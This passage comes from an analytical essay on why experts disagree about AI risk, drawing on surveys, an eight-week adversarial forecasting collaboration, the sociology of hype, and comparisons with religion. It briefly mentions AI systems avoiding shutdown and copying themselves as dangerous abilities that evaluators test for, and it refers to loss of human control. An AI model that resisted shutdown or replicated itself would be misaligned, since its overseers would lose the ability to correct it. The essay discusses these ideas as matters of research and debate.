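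Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. Many arguments about AI risk centre on instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. But 63% of the experts had never heard of it or knew only the name. Among people at least fairly familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought we could always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

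The link between knowledge and concern was modest. Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were somewhat less likely to believe that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, which means the two answers share about 5% of their variation. Concern may also lead to knowledge, since people who find arguments about AI risk convincing have more reason to study them. Most of the safety researchers in the survey came from a fellowship for studying AI risk.

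An experiment within the survey gives a little evidence on whether ignorance of the arguments is the main cause of scepticism. Field randomly assigned each participant to read one of three short warnings about technology or a short, ordinary news article. If ignorance were the main cause, the warnings should have changed more minds than the article did. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but Field found no clear difference between the texts. However, only 87 people got that far in the survey, and a few minutes' reading is a weak substitute for knowing a subject.

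Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because the most worried people had gaps too, knowing slightly less about practical machine learning than the others did. A sceptic could use the same data to argue that people are alarmed about AI because they don't know how it works.

### Eight weeks of argument

If people disagreed mainly because they hadn't heard each other's arguments, a long and careful debate should bring them closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes such a debate, held in April and May 2023. The organisers recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparable) by 2100. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The organisers found the 11 concerned participants, all experts, through the project's funder,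 Open Philanthropy, and through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

Over eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants read background material, argued online and in video calls, and revised their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31 hours. The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the debate. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

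The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The organisers expected the answer to a top crux to close, on average, only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

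The size of the gap helps to explain this. A probability of 0.12% means odds of about 1 to 830, and 20% means odds of 1 to 4. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely to appear in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Even strong evidence, ten times as likely to appear in the first world, would raise 0.12% only to about 1.2%. The 5% is also an average over the possible answers, and an unlikely answer could change people's minds much more.

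Extinction is a different question from the singularity, because superintelligence might arrive quickly and harm nobody. But the two groups also disagreed about timing. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. Yet the median date for AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. So they disagreed about how soon AI would go further once it was close to human level. Good's prediction depends on the same step, from machines that match people to machines far beyond them.

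Progress in many AI abilities and the near-term economic effects of AI were not strong cruxes. This may help explain why the dispute has continued despite so much progress since 2023. Someone who already expected very capable AI has little reason to change a forecast about 2100 when AI passes another test.

The groups also reasoned differently. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after people arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. The sceptics thought such arguments had a poor record of predicting the future. A reader of the post suggested that this difference comes from the positions themselves, because someone who predicts a break with history has to argue for it, while a sceptic can point to the past.

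The sceptics met more deadlines and spent longer on each question, so the organisers speculate that they may have been more conscientious. Early reviewers wondered whether the concerned group was more open to new experiences. Nobody measured either trait. The institute had chosen the superforecasters for their forecasting, so they would probably have been diligent whatever they thought about AI.

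The lack of agreement isn't strong evidence that either side was unreasonable. The organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly, which made agreement harder to reach. Scholars in other fields who have worked with their opponents also give mixed reports. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% described a change in beliefs, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

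In the AI debate, both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. Relying on peers in this way can be sensible, since they may notice something important. But if everyone waits for colleagues to change their minds first, a whole group can keep an opinion that many members would have given up on their own.

### How expectations attract money

Sociologists of expectations study the effects predictions have in the present, such as attracting money, staff and political support, whether or not they come true. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, applied this approach to AI by studying its history since 1955 and interviewing 25 specialists in the United Kingdom between 2017 and 2019. Many admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to convince investors and secure funds. They also worried that hype would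 harm their research by leading people to expect, or fear, more than the specialists could deliver.

Both concerns have a basis in history. Funding for AI fell in the mid-1970s and again in the early 1990s, after researchers failed to keep ambitious promises. Researchers call these periods "AI winters", although Galanos objects that work on many applications continued through them. The academics interviewed by Field and colleagues attributed their scepticism partly to this record of broken promises. People can infer too much from that record, however, because the past failures involved different methods and far less computing power.

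The admissions in Galanos's interviews are good evidence that researchers exaggerate in funding applications, but much weaker evidence about the singularity. A researcher who promises a useful product a year earlier than is realistic may have no opinion about an intelligence explosion. Galanos attributes the picture of AI as utopia or nightmare to influential public figures with no technical expertise in AI.

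*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) draws on statements and documents from the leaders of today's AI companies to argue that inflated promises about AGI have attracted record investment and political attention, though AGI has no clear definition and nobody has shown that it is feasible. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that firms constantly claim AGI is near, and that these claims influence many debates about AI's effects on society. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) treats AI as a political idea that well-known commentators use to mobilise people.

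Anyone can observe that company leaders make these promises and that investors fund their companies, but nobody can yet confirm that the promises are inflated, because that depends on the future. It is also hard to know how much of the money the promises attracted. Investors could see that AI was improving and that OpenAI's revenue had grown faster than forecasters predicted, which would have interested them even if no one had mentioned AGI. Comparing similar companies that make different promises would better test how much the promises affect investment.

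Some critics think that money also limits what researchers can say. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, editors of a journal issue on AI and power, who argue that the wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" seem to limit what mainstream computer science publications can contain. A company researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues described nearly the opposite problem, saying that academics could not talk about recursive self-improvement for fear of losing funding. Both could be right about different places. But if each side believes the other controls what researchers may say, each can dismiss the other's apparent consensus as the result of pressure.

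### Who is most certain

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed that certainty depends on how close people are to the technical work. In his 1990 book on the guidance of American nuclear missiles, the people who produced the technical knowledge knew its weaknesses, and people who were hostile to the programme or committed to a rival one also had doubts. Those in between, who supported the programme but did not do the technical work, were the most certain. MacKenzie called this the certainty trough, because the middle group sits at the lowest point on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work.

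If AI followed this pattern, the surest proponents would be executives, investors and commentators. Galanos's observation that non-specialists spread the most utopian and dystopian claims fits it well. The interviews by Field and colleagues fit less well, because the people closest to the most advanced models thought the path was clearest. But these people were also employees committed to their companies' plans, so they occupied two of MacKenzie's positions at once.

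Engineers who tested missiles had direct knowledge of them that outsiders lacked, but no one has direct knowledge of what an AI that does all of a researcher's job would do, because no one has built one yet. People who work on today's models have better evidence about the next model, but not necessarily about the tenth one after it.

A proper test would involve asking engineers, managers, investors and outside critics for the same dated forecast, along with the range they consider 90% likely. If the certainty trough holds, managers and investors would give the narrowest ranges. Asking only whether people are optimistic would not measure their certainty, since an engineer can think an intelligence explosion likely and still be very unsure when it would happen.

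### Communities that share their reasoning

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe how people who work on AI safety form their beliefs. They examine online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities have joined several overlapping groups, including effective altruists and people who study threats to human survival, into one community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations. Large donations have helped it grow, including money from the cryptocurrency businessman Sam Bankman-Fried before his company went bankrupt.

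The forums, prizes and donations are documented. The claim that they reinforce each other's effects, so that a community spreads its beliefs as it grows, is a plausible interpretation, but it could apply to any successful research field. Biologists also train newcomers, award prizes and read each other's work, and people don't generally doubt biology because of this.

Agreement should carry less weight when the people who agree share the same habits. If ten forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they read the same forums and use the same models, their average is only as precise as that of about 1.8 independent forecasters. With a hundred such forecasters, the figure is still below 2. The same applies to academics who learned their scepticism from the same teachers and reviewers.

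The opinions in several studies of this disagreement may be less independent than the number of participants suggests, because many participants came through the same networks. The concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate came largely through effective altruism. Field found most of the survey's safety researchers through one fellowship, and some of the interviewees through a similar programme.

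Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside academia, leaving behind its problems and perhaps some of its strengths. One of those strengths is likely review by sceptical strangers. But Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) read 81 peer-reviewed papers about existential risk from AI and still found many bold claims with little support, including assumptions of accelerating growth.

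A considerable share of those papers tied the loss of human control to machines becoming conscious or self-aware. Sceptics are right to object to this, but an intelligence explosion doesn't require conscious machines. Bareis and colleagues searched academic databases in September 2024 and acknowledge that much of the debate takes place in blogs and books. Their review is therefore a fair criticism of the academic literature up to that date, but it doesn't apply to the measurements that METR and others have published since.

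### The comparison with religion

Belief in the singularity reminds many people of religion. The scholar of religion Robert Geraci compares some predictions about AI with the apocalyptic hopes of early Christians, who expected God to overthrow a corrupt world and give the righteous new, purified bodies. In the AI predictions, people escape ageing and death by merging with machines or becoming computer programs, and evolution or technological progress brings this about instead of God.

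Kurzweil has made it easy to compare belief in the singularity to religion. Fisher and Severini recall that when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he replied, "Not yet." They also note that the writer Meghan O'Gieblyn has found strong similarities, and perhaps a direct historical link, between singularity believers and the French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin.

Ethnographers have looked for religious hopes among ordinary transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits. At a small transhumanist conference at a British university, one speaker called for using technology to end suffering. The discussion then turned to future people who might no longer be recognisably human and would live among the stars. An observer can record these statements, but calling them religious is an interpretation. The speaker mentioned Buddhism as an earlier attempt to end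 suffering. This could mean that transhumanism resembles a religion, or only that religions and technologists sometimes care about the same problems.

The comparison with religion may help explain why the singularity attracts people and why some keep believing in it when predictions fail. It fits Kurzweil's cosmic destiny much better than it fits an estimate of the returns to research, which a new measurement could overturn. It also applies to some sceptics, because the belief that human minds have something no machine could ever reproduce has a long religious history in the idea of the soul. That history doesn't refute Searle or Penrose, whose arguments have to be answered on their merits.

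### Beliefs that suit their holders

People in the debate often explain their opponents' beliefs by temperament or self-interest. Fisher and Severini collect several examples. Hinton attributes the difference between technology's optimists and pessimists to mood, and says he worries because he is "mildly depressed". The investor Marc Andreessen calls the pessimists naive or self-interested, and the AI critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the optimism to a political ideology. These explanations are mostly of people's views on whether AI will be good or bad for humans, but critics use similar ones against anyone who expects a singularity.

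Explaining a belief by the interests of the person who holds it can't show that the belief is false. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion is coming, and the head of an AI company says that it is. Because such claims attract investors, suppose also that the executive would be 90% likely to say this if it were true and 80% likely if it were false. The statement then raises the probability from 20% to about 22%. The executive's interest makes the statement very weak evidence, but the probability would fall only if the executive were more likely to make the claim when it was false than when it was true.

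Statements against a person's interest can be much stronger evidence than statements that serve it. Suppose we put the chance of an intelligence explosion at 20%, and an AI company executive would be 30% likely to admit that none was coming if that were true, but only 5% likely to say so if it were false. Hearing the admission would lower our estimate to 4%. For the same reason, a warning from Hinton, who left Google in 2023 over fears about AI, deserves more weight than a sales pitch, although he could still be mistaken.

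Researchers in both camps can benefit from their beliefs, but that doesn't show that either camp is wrong. If one says that an intelligence explosion will happen by a certain date and the other says that it won't, one of them must be right. Company researchers gain money and importance if superintelligence is near. Academics can gain respect from colleagues by doubting it, and people who study AI's present harms may get more attention and funding if the public worries less about distant ones. Andreessen accuses others of self-interest, but as an AI investor he would gain from the lighter regulation his own view supports.

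Motives matter more when outsiders can't examine the evidence. If a company publishes the data behind its estimate of r, economists can repeat the calculation, and it makes little difference what the company hoped to find. If it publishes only the estimate, they have good reason to ask who chose the data, what the company left out, and whether it would have published a less convenient result.
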